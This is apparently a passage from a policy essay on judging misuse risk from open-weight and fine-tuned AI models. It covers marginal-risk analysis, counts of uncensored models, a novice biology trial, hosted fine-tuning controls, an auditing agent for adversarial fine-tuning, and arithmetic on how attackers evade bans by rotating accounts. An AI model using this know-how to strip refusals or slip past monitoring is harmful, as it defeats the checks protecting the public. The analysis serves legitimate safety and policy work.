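First, the assessor names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. For the images, the perpetrators are mostly individuals and online groups who target public figures or people they know. Second, the assessor describes the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of a bot on the messaging app Telegram had generated more than 100,000 sexualized images of women with older techniques. Third, the assessor lists existing defences. For example, online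 platforms can take images down, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates removals between them.

The assessor asks what open models add only at the fourth step. In this case they add a lot, because someone can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and once that variant is public, people with no expertise can use it. The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the technology from spreading, because many image generators run on a laptop or a phone, but they thought it was feasible to act against variants made for this purpose. Finally, the assessor sets out the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how much misuse will move to anonymous or encrypted platforms. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

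In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, attackers already had good tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. They rated the marginal risk as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents can now find previously unknown software flaws, which helps whoever uses them first. Someone would have to repeat the analysis to find out whether the 2024 rating still holds.

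Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show an increase in risk. That distinction matters for the burden of proof, because a lack of evidence for marginal risk is easy to mistake for evidence that there is none. Some of the 25 researchers worked for organizations that would benefit from that mistake, including Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

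The procedure also depends on what the assessor compares the release with. An open-weight model that is exactly as capable as the best closed one can still add to what an attacker can do, because the closed model has safeguards that the open model's worst variant lacks. Comparing only raw ability therefore understates what the release adds. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that closed models are safe, when their safeguards can fail. The right comparison is with what an attacker can actually get out of the closed model, which is harder to measure than a test score.

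Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to add a marginal-risk analysis to their worst-case tests and use it to decide how much scrutiny a release deserves. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation, and one well below them would need only light measures. They also complain that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

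Kapoor and colleagues did not claim that the framework was enough to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh added risk against benefits, and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The second gap is a problem for replacing worst-case testing with assessments of marginal risk, because an open-ended attempt to make a model as dangerous as possible is one of the few ways to find such dangers before an attacker does.

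### How small additions accumulate

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, described a high-level consensus that assessors should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. The 2026 edition presents marginal risk as one approach among others and notes that estimates of it are complex and depend on context. It also warns that the increases from successive releases can compound into a large total even if each of them looks acceptable, which is now the main reply to the use of marginal risk.

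Small increases in risk can add up when each developer measures only against the previous release. In an invented example, attackers at first succeed in 0.15% of attempts. A first model raises this to 0.20%, and its developer correctly reports adding only 0.05 percentage points. The next developer starts from 0.20%, adds another 0.05 points and reports the same small figure. After ten such releases, attackers succeed in 0.65% of attempts. With 100 attempts a year, expected annual successes have risen from 0.15 to 0.65, more than four times as many. A regulator who approved any release that added less than 0.1 points would have approved all ten.

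Two developers can also each use the other's release to excuse their own. Suppose each is about to release a model that would raise the rate from 0.15% to 0.20%. Each can truthfully say that its release will make no difference, because the other model is coming out anyway. If both reason this way, both release their models and the rate goes up, though neither admits to raising it.

The worst-variant standard avoids this problem because it compares every model with the same threshold T. An assessor could also give marginal-risk analysis a fixed reference point, either by measuring every release against the tools available on a set date or by limiting the total added risk from all releases. Either change would produce hard cases in which a developer fails partly because of what earlier developers released. Tse and colleagues make a milder proposal, that developers periodically review whether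 cumulative progress has shifted the right threshold.

But the arithmetic also works only if nothing else changes. Ten releases of equal ability don't add ten increments, because once the first stripped copy (a copy without its refusals) is available, the other nine give an attacker little new. Defences can also improve in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several for biology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, though it notes that there is little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-related harms. Accumulation is a serious worry when each model is more capable than the last and defences don't keep up, but a long list of releases isn't enough to show that this has happened.

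### How common stripped models are

If almost nobody made harmful variants, the worst variant would be mostly hypothetical. Researchers have tried to count harmful variants on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), the older of two such counts, identifies 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, which is less than 2%. The number of new ones per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or roughly 179 million in total. Hugging Face had flagged only about one in six of them under its content policy.

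The download figures are less alarming than they look. The most popular entry, with 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model. Its developer published it before training it to behave as an assistant, so nobody had removed any such training from it. The ten most popular entries together account for at least 43 million downloads, so a typical uncensored model has far fewer than the average. Download counts also don't distinguish criminals from users such as novelists whose usual model refuses to write violent scenes.

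The later count distinguishes new models from copies. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), researchers searched the site with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific publishers had posted. They used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates, so some entries are probably in the wrong category. This left 12,360 repositories connected with the removal of safeguards:

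| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

The headline total is therefore more than three times the number of original models. But the copies also matter, because compression lets a model run on cheaper hardware, and there are more than two compressed copies for each original. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Someone who installs one of these applications may get a model without refusals even if they never looked for one.

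These numbers are a reply to critics who doubt that anyone will make the worst variant. The share of users who make one doesn't matter because, as Tse and colleagues note, one professional team can remove a model's safeguards for everyone else. B should describe that team, while N counts everyone willing to misuse the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a variant from a hosting site is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but determined ones can find copies elsewhere. Casper and colleagues add that platforms struggle to identify the offending models.

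Critics can also use the same numbers to argue that a new release may add little harm. Let S* be the highest danger score among all the variants that are already public. If thousands of stripped models are available, a new release gives attackers more ability only to the extent that its worst variant scores above S*. A model whose worst variant scores 50 adds very little if another with a score of 55 has been online for a year. It does add something if it is easier to run or better in a particular language, but its score alone is no reason to expect a new kind of harm. The accumulation problem applies here too, because each release that raises S* makes the next one look less significant.

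Much less is known about how people use models stripped of their safeguards than about how many such models exist. Many cases of misuse for sexual imagery have been documented. For text models, Casper and colleagues cite research that found variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, which shows that someone intended harm but not how much harm followed. None of these sources documents a mass-casualty attack that depended on a fine-tuned variant.

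Most variants are not built for harm. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested eight public relatives of a small Llama model, including the base model it came from. On average they scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the official chat version, though one scored 6.2 points higher. The sample was hand-picked and included some deliberately unsafe models, so it is weak evidence about averages across the whole site, but it illustrates how far a typical variant can be from the worst one.

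### A laboratory trial with novices

Counting models helps estimate N, but estimating p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, requires watching people try. The largest public experiment of this kind in biology ran from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the providers' safety classifiers switched off.

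Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and laboratories use it to carry genes into cells. Nobody gave the participants protocols or told them which materials to use. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

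Four people in the group with models managed it (5.2%), against five in the group without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that the models made people less likely to succeed. On the single task of growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. People with models also got further on average. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them.

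The study measured added ability directly, by comparing people who had the models with people who had the next best alternative. Its result also counts against using test scores as a guide to harm. Participants could use o3, which by METR's account had outscored experts on most of OpenAI's biology tests, but novices with access to o3 and several other leading models were not measurably better at completing the sequence.

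Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. First, experts write the test questions, and they can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question, which novices often can't. The models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and participants didn't catch the errors. Second, the participants may have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access to one never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

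So a variant's score on written tests may greatly overstate D, at least when the user is a novice. This supports the critics but doesn't settle the matter, because the trial has several limits. The most important is that few people finished. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the group without models and 40.4% of the group with them to complete the core tasks, but only nine people did in total. The results are therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

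This result rules out little. In the invented example, the variant raised the chance of success from 0.15% to 0.20%, a factor of 1.33. That is close to the trial's best estimate, and a trial of 153 people had almost no chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues can reasonably claim to have found no sign of a very large effect in mid-2025, but they can't exclude the small additions that accumulate over many releases.

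The trial didn't test the worst case either. Nobody had fine-tuned the models for misuse, and the models are more than a year old. The participants were novices, and a model stripped of its safeguards might be more useful to someone with a biology degree. These limits suggest that the trial understates what the worst variant of a current model could add. But the trial also makes real attacks look easier than they are, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the stages separately instead of carrying out a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

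### When the worst case should decide

N and p are poorly known for the most serious harms, so proponents of the standard conclude that it is safer to decide by the worst case. Decision theorists call this the maximin rule, under which a person chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is.

An attacker chooses which variant to use and will prefer the most useful one, so an assessor predicting a competent attacker's choice should look at that variant too. Taking the maximum over variants is therefore not in itself an application of maximin. The assessment becomes pessimistic when the assessor also assumes the worst about matters of chance, namely that the attacker exists and the attack works. The release rule is pessimistic in this way if it forbids a release as soon as S reaches T, whatever the estimates of N and p.

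Following maximin can mean giving up benefits to avoid a very unlikely disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model brings benefits worth 50 and some probability of a disaster with a harm of 1,000, while withholding it brings 0. Under maximin, the developer should withhold the model at any probability above zero. A developer who goes by expected value should release it if the probability is below 5%. The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin led to absurd conclusions in ordinary life. In a 1975 critique of the philosopher John Rawls, he imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago. Because the flight to Chicago might crash, maximin requires the New Yorker to take the dull job.

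In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepted that maximin is a bad general rule but argued that it is reasonable under certain conditions. He took three of them from Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. He added that the feared outcome must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could block any proposal by imagining a disaster.

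Whether these conditions hold depends on the harm. Probabilities are unreliable for biological attacks, where there are few past cases to count and the best trial so far had nine completions. They are more reliable for fraud and sexual imagery, which are common enough to measure. A man-made epidemic clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, but a wave of persuasive scam emails does not. Realism depends partly on choosing a sensible B. It remains in dispute for biology, where the laboratory trial is modest evidence that novices would still find the work very hard.

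The condition about gains fails most often. Companies, researchers and speakers of minority languages get real value from models they can customize, so they care a good deal about gains above the minimum. How much they lose without open weights depends on the alternative. If the model isn't released at all, they lose everything it offers. If the developer offers it through hosted fine-tuning, they lose only the difference between the two, which is smaller but still matters to people who can't send their data to another company. A rule that applies only above T also leaves them free to customize every weaker model. The condition may come close to holding for a few very capable models, but it doesn't hold for open models in general.

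Maximin favours caution only if the cautious option avoids the worst outcome. When equally dangerous variants of other models are already public, withholding one more model does not avoid it, because an attacker can still use the others. The worst outcome is then the same whether or not the developer releases the model, so maximin recommends neither option. It recommends withholding only if the new model's worst variant would score above S*. A developer who follows maximin therefore has to ask what the release would add, as does one who follows Kapoor and colleagues.

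In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who fix on a vivid disaster tend to neglect how improbable it is. He adds that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because acting and holding back both carry risks and the principle would forbid both. Withholding a model's weights can also lead to harm. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can run open models on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to attacks, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that if many products depend on the same few models, one fault could affect all of them at once. An assessor who considers only the worst outcome of releasing a model has not fully applied maximin, which compares the worst outcomes of all the options.

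Sunstein also objects that the condition about gains makes Gardiner's version almost trivial. People don't need a special principle to justify avoiding a possible catastrophe when they would give up next to nothing by doing so. Gardiner's conditions don't apply to the hard cases, where caution means giving up a lot. This is a fair point about open weights, where the argument is largely about how much caution would require giving up.

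Still, Sunstein allows that regulators may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcome when it would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to it, as long as they also count the burdens and dangers the precaution creates. A developer could apply this to a model whose worst variant would give far more help with biological weapons than anything already public, and could keep the weights private while offering the model by other means. If a model would mainly help people write scams, the developer has no good reason to judge it by its worst variant alone, because the developer can estimate how many people would use that variant and how much they would gain.

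## Monitoring and revoking fine-tuned models that the provider hosts

A variant made through hosted fine-tuning stays on the provider's servers, where the provider handles every request to it and can switch it off. Under the worst-variant standard, it still gets the same score as an identical variant on a stranger's computer. Critics object that the provider's controls, which capability tests don't measure, make the hosted variant much less dangerous.

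### From sign-up to shutdown

Before a customer trains a model, the provider can ask for proof of identity, as banks do. This makes it harder for someone to open a second account after losing the first, but it does little to stop an attacker who takes over an honest customer's account. The website rud.is (2026), summarizing a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, describes attacks in which someone used a compromised account or access key against the customer it belonged to. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests together.

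The provider can then screen the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers OpenAI models sold through its Azure cloud service, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds content above a set severity level, the training job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure.

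After training, the provider can test the variant before anyone uses it. Microsoft simulates conversations with the variant and won't deploy it if it gives harmful answers too often. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, lists 13 test categories, from harassment to advice on illicit acts. Each has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a variant that falls short. These tests check for objectionable content rather than dangerous ability. Neither company's list has a category specifically for biological weapons or hacking, so a pass is weak evidence about D in those fields.

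Once a fine-tuned variant is in use, filters can block individual requests and responses, and the provider can look for suspicious patterns over time. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for this purpose for up to 30 days, and they may include customers' prompts and the model's responses.

If the provider finds misuse, it can ban the account. Microsoft usually gives customers a chance to explain or fix the problem first, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Bans are fairly routine. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automatic safeguards and its own investigators. That figure doesn't measure how many offenders Anthropic missed or how many came back under another name.

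Lastly, the provider can withdraw the variant or the model it came from. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page allows OpenAI to retire a model early over safety or compliance concerns. Retiring a model also disables every variant made from it, including those of honest customers.

Developers of open-weight models have none of these six controls over people who download the weights. A company that hosts an open-weight model can apply them to its customers, but anyone it turns away can download the weights instead.

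### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

These controls are useful only if the provider can detect harmful variants. Checking training examples one by one is not enough, because a dataset can produce a harmful variant even when each example looks harmless. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes a more thorough check, in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, acts as an auditing agent that investigates one fine-tuning job at a time and chooses its own next step.

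The agent has access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned variant. It can read individual training examples or get a summary of the whole dataset, and it can compare both models' answers to the same question. It can also run the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, adapt them to any pattern it has noticed in the training data, and write short programs. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains its reasons. A score of 0 to 2 means minimal risk, and 9 or 10 means severe and systematic safety failures. The provider chooses a cut-off and treats every job at or above it as harmful.

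The researchers tested the agent on 13 variants of OpenAI models, all made through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Eight reproduced attacks from earlier research that had got past the existing checks. The other five were legitimate. Two were trained on general datasets for training assistants, one on data about proteins and disease, one on data in the Kashmiri language, and one on insecure code written for teaching. With each set of tools, the agent audited every variant 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful variants and 100 of legitimate ones. The table shows the share of audits of harmful variants that the agent flagged at three false-alarm rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of audits of legitimate variants that it flagged.

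| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training examples, both models and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

A fixed set of harmful requests, similar to the tests that OpenAI and Microsoft describe, caught fewer than a fifth of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Some variants looked fairly safe on those requests and misbehaved only under conditions that their makers knew. The agent got clues about the possible conditions from the training data and could then try them on the variant.

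With all its tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. Its average detection rate of 56.2% overstates the protection, because a well-informed attacker would choose the kind of attack that the agent catches least often. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed, and they don't consider the agent ready for commercial use. But a basic audit took only several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120.

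### What false alarms cost

The 1% false-alarm rate reflects one audit that reached the cut-off out of the agent's 100 audits of honest jobs. Raising the cut-off to exclude that audit reduces the detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%. Even if the 100 audits had been independent, one false alarm would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 5%. They weren't independent, because they covered only five jobs, some of which the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

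Because nearly all customers are honest, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If a provider handled 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and ten were harmful, an agent with the study's rates would flag five or six of the harmful jobs and about 100 honest ones, so about 19 of every 20 alarms would be false. If 100 of the jobs were harmful, almost two in three alarms would still be false. In the case with ten harmful jobs, accepting a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 400 more honest jobs a month and catch, on average, less than one more harmful job.

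The burden depends on how the provider responds to an alarm. If a person spends half an hour reviewing each flagged job, the 1% rate takes about 53 hours a month, which a large company can easily manage. If the provider blocks the job automatically, it turns away 100 paying customers a month. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected training files that were clean and complied with its policies, and gave no clear reason. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a dataset that had passed earlier now produced a failing variant, and a reply says that OpenAI had issued a fix. Forum complaints are one-sided and can't show how often this happens, but they do show how a false alarm affects the customer.

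Some false alarms involve variants that are less safe, even though the customer meant no harm. The Kashmiri variant sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. Qi and colleagues had already found in 2023 that honest training can weaken refusals by accident. A provider may have good reason to block such a variant, but no reason to punish the customer. It therefore needs stronger evidence to ban an account than to block a variant, and a single risk score doesn't separate the two decisions.

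### From controls to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to work out how much harm the controls prevent, which detection rates don't show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's example is for an imaginary company whose assistant, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

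The company first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to the harm. It then pays a red team, people hired to test a system by attacking it, to get answers to those requests despite the safeguards. Graders compare each answer with what the assistant would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester relating the time spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests answered.

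The company measures account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the company tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. The penalty is based on how long a second red team takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts adjust this figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

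All this effort goes into one quantity, E(r), the total time a person needs to get past the safeguards for r requests. Suppose that someone with an unguarded assistant would make Q useful requests a week. They would need r/Q weeks for r requests. With safeguards, they need r/Q + E(r) weeks to get equally far:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after a given time. The company then estimates the distribution of how long attackers are willing to persist, and averages p over it. Using this average as p in the earlier formula, R = N × p × H, gives the expected yearly harm, and p now depends on how much the safeguards slow attackers down. Finally, the company subtracts the harm that would occur if the assistant didn't exist.

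As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year start a project, and 1% of those who see it through succeed.

| | Weeks needed | Share who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 30 | 6% | 0.06 |

The safeguards cut the number of successes the assistant adds each year from 0.37 to 0.03. That removes more than nine-tenths of the added risk, even though anyone can get past the safeguards with 20 weeks of work. This is a good reason not to dismiss a safeguard as soon as somebody breaks it.

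Safeguards can also fail suddenly, for instance when someone publishes a method that defeats all of them at once. Clymer and colleagues simulate such a failure while many novices are partway through their projects. The simulated risk takes three months to rise above the limit, so a company that responds within one month stays below it. Both figures are illustrative, and the researchers call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They also say this kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, because the damage may come before the company can react.

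### What changes when the customer can fine-tune

The safety case covers an assistant whose weights the customer can't change. Several of its assumptions need revision if the company also sells fine-tuning.

It assumes the red team tests the same model customers use. Fine-tuning can give each customer a different model, so the company would have to let the red team fine-tune its own variants. A tester who can't fine-tune will probably overestimate how long it takes to get harmful answers.

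The shape of E(r) changes as well. Someone working against refusals may have to spend effort on every new request, but a customer whose variant no longer refuses only had to make that effort once. After that, only filters, monitoring and bans slow the customer down. The imaginary company also retrains its assistant and filters every 24 hours to fix newly found weaknesses. The new filters would protect against a customer's variant, but the variant would keep its old weights unless the company retrained it too.

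The safety case also uses the assistant without safeguards as the upper limit on danger, since the assistant can be no more helpful than that even if every safeguard fails. Fine-tuning can raise this limit by adding new ability (G in the earlier notation). The increase may be small for a novice working alone, but an expert could prepare training data for novices to upload. To test for this, the red team should include people who know the dangerous field as well as people who are good at beating safeguards.

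The safety case also relies on the claim that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. A customer who fine-tunes the model can remove one of them, its refusals. The argument holds only if the other safeguards are strong enough without refusals.

### Long projects and short ones

The protection that bans give depends mostly on the length of the harmful project. Suppose an attacker has a harmful hosted variant and needs 30 successful sessions with it. In each session, the provider has a 10% chance of stopping the session and banning the account. With a single account, the attacker must get through all 30 sessions undetected, and the probability of that is 0.9^30, or about 4%.

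If the attacker has five accounts and uses them in turn, keeping everything learned from the earlier ones, the attacker can be banned four times and still continue. Completing 30 sessions leads to 3.3 bans on average, so the attacker finishes about 75% of the time.

| | One account | Five accounts in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sessions needed | 4% | 75% |
| 3 sessions needed | 73% | more than 99.9% |

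If the project needs only three sessions, the attacker finishes 73% of the time with a single account. So revocation protects only against long projects, and only if the ban keeps out the person and not just the account. Better monitoring helps somewhat. If each session had a 30% chance of detection, an attacker with five accounts would finish the long project only about 1% of the time. But finishing would take about 13 bans on average, so an attacker with 20 or 30 accounts could still do it.

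The example assumes that every account already has a harmful variant. If the attacker must instead order a new variant for each account, each order must also pass the screening. Suppose the auditing agent stops 56% of these variants before use, and the provider bans the account each time. An attacker with five accounts then finishes the long project about 24% of the time instead of 75%. Controls that each miss many attempts can together provide useful protection, provided that the attacker loses an account with each rejection. If the attacker can resubmit the job instead, and the audits are independent, at least one of three attempts gets through 82% of the time.

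Evidence suggests that banned users often return through new accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models. The companies used commercial services that resell access, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying, "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place." One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

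This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors' conduct, and the case differs from the example. The accused companies have a lot of money, and they used Claude without fine-tuning it. They wanted help with things like coding, which looks more ordinary than questions about weapons. A novice with a few thousand dollars may find a ban much harder to get around. Still, a provider needs evidence to assume that each attacker has only one account.

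Detecting unauthorized access can take much longer than revoking it, as a 2026 incident at Anthropic shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which was running without the filters that block dangerous biology. The access lasted several weeks, with Mythos Preview available for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors weren't fine-tuning customers, but the response time in a safety case has to include both detection and revocation, and detection took nearly all of the time here.

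### What the provider can't take back or see

Proponents of the worst-variant standard can accept all of this and still doubt that hosted controls deserve much credit. Published work shows people can evade providers' screening, and the auditing agent missed over 40% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Evasion matters less if later controls catch the misuse, so the larger worry is what happens once a harmful variant is running.

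After a provider withdraws a variant, customers still have the answers it gave them. They can use those answers to train another model, as the three companies allegedly did with Claude's, passing on some of the variant's ability to a model the provider can't withdraw. Collecting enough answers takes many exchanges, which gives the provider more chances to notice.

Providers also leave some gaps in monitoring on purpose, to protect privacy. Microsoft lets approved customers with sensitive data opt out of having their conversations stored and reviewed by staff. OpenAI offers "zero data retention", which means it doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI admits that its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately, although some serious risks become visible only across several.

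OpenAI offers zero retention for the main services through which customers use models, but not for fine-tuning jobs. It may therefore have a customer's training file but no record of how anyone later used the variant. OpenAI has to approve customers for zero retention, so an unknown novice is unlikely to get it. The missing record matters more if someone takes over an approved customer's account or misuses a product that the customer has built on the model.

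OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with this gap differently. Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but considered it essential for catching sophisticated attacks that span many requests. Since it accepted that risk, Anthropic presumably thinks that monitoring single requests misses a lot.

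OpenAI has instead developed Private Safety Processing, in which automated programs look for patterns across a customer's interactions. They send OpenAI a short signal about the type of risk, and its staff can't see the conversations unless the customer chooses to share them. This could close much of the gap, but it makes false alarms harder to deal with, because the easiest way to identify them is human review, and here the reviewer depends on the customer for the evidence. That works when an honest company is investigating one of its own users, but if the customer is the attacker, OpenAI has to decide based on the signal alone. In some cases, OpenAI can also remove a customer's zero retention for particular models to investigate severe risks, but its policy is to tell the customer in writing beforehand, which would warn an attacker.

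If someone steals the weights, the provider loses all six controls. The probability of theft is hard to estimate, but even a small one can matter. Suppose a model would cause 100 times as much expected harm if its weights were stolen as it does on the provider's servers, and the chance of theft is 1% a year. Theft would then account for about half of the model's total expected harm. The harm also depends on the thief. A government might keep the weights for its own use, while a criminal group might publish them. The risk of theft is a reason to protect the weights and to know how dangerous the worst variant would be, but not to treat a hosted model as if its weights were already public.

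### A fair test of a hosted model

A fair test would measure how much help an attacker can get through the service while the controls are running. The testers would sign up as ordinary customers, fine-tune variants through the service and try to complete a stand-in for a harmful project. When the provider banned them, they would continue with a new account, after whatever delay and expense a real attacker would face. The staff who run the controls shouldn't know about the test, so that it measures how long they normally take to notice an attacker.

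This is still a worst-case test, so testers should look for the most damaging strategy available to an attacker with resources B. That includes using the kind of attack that screening catches least often and the least monitored type of account the attacker could get. Testers should report results for short and long projects separately, because an average would hide the difference between 4% and 73%. They should also report how many honest customers the same settings would block, since a provider could get a perfect result by rejecting everyone.

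The provider should still measure S, the score of the worst variant with no outside controls. If S is below the threshold T, the model is acceptable on this measure even if every control fails, and the more elaborate test is unnecessary. If S is above T, the case for offering fine-tuning depends on the controls and the security of the weights, and the provider should have to show that both are good enough. This will probably be very hard where a few sessions could cause severe harm, and the hosted model should then get nearly the same verdict as if it were judged on S alone.

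## What the developer answers for and what the attacker answers for

When someone fine-tunes a model to misuse it, they are the obvious person to blame. Some critics of the worst-variant standard conclude that the variant's danger shouldn't count against the developer, who released a different model. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "responsibility", a word with at least four meanings.

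Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and a man downloads them, trains away the refusals and uses the variant to shut down a hospital's computers. The company helped cause the attack if it would have been impossible or less likely without the company's model. Whether that is so is a question of fact, similar to marginal risk but about a single event. Moral blame depends on what people knew and could control. The man deserves most of it, though the company may deserve some if it knew such an attack was likely and ignored the risk.

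Legal liability means a court can punish someone or make them pay. It doesn't always require blame, since many legal systems make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products however careful they were. A duty to take precautions applies before anything has gone wrong. For example, the owner of a swimming pool may have to fence it even if no child ever comes near.

When used as a measurement, the worst-variant standard helps estimate how large the company's causal contribution could be. When used as a release rule, it requires the company to take precautions. It can make the company liable only when used as a legal test, and even then the law can base liability on carelessness rather than on the variant itself.

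### The argument from the attacker's free choice

The objection runs as follows:

1. The attacker freely chooses to make the variant and to use it.
2. One person's free choice breaks the chain of responsibility leading back to anyone else.
3. So the attacker, and not the developer, is responsible for the harm the variant does.
4. So an assessor should not count the variant's danger against the developer's model.

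The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended something close to premise 2 in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. As the flames are dying out, a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that the second man caused the forest fire and the first did not, even though it wouldn't have happened without the cigarette. If an ordinary breeze had carried the flames into the forest, the first man would have caused the fire.

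On their account, the second person's act breaks the chain only if it is free, deliberate and informed, so an act done under threat or by mistake doesn't break it. Hart and Honoré also accepted that people can be liable for giving others an opportunity to do harm. In the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court made the decorator pay, because the reason he should have locked the door was to prevent theft.

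American law has a similar rule. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a criminal's act doesn't free a careless person from liability if the risk of such an act is what made their conduct careless. So premise 2 is false as a general claim, because it fails wherever someone has a duty to guard against other people's wrongdoing.

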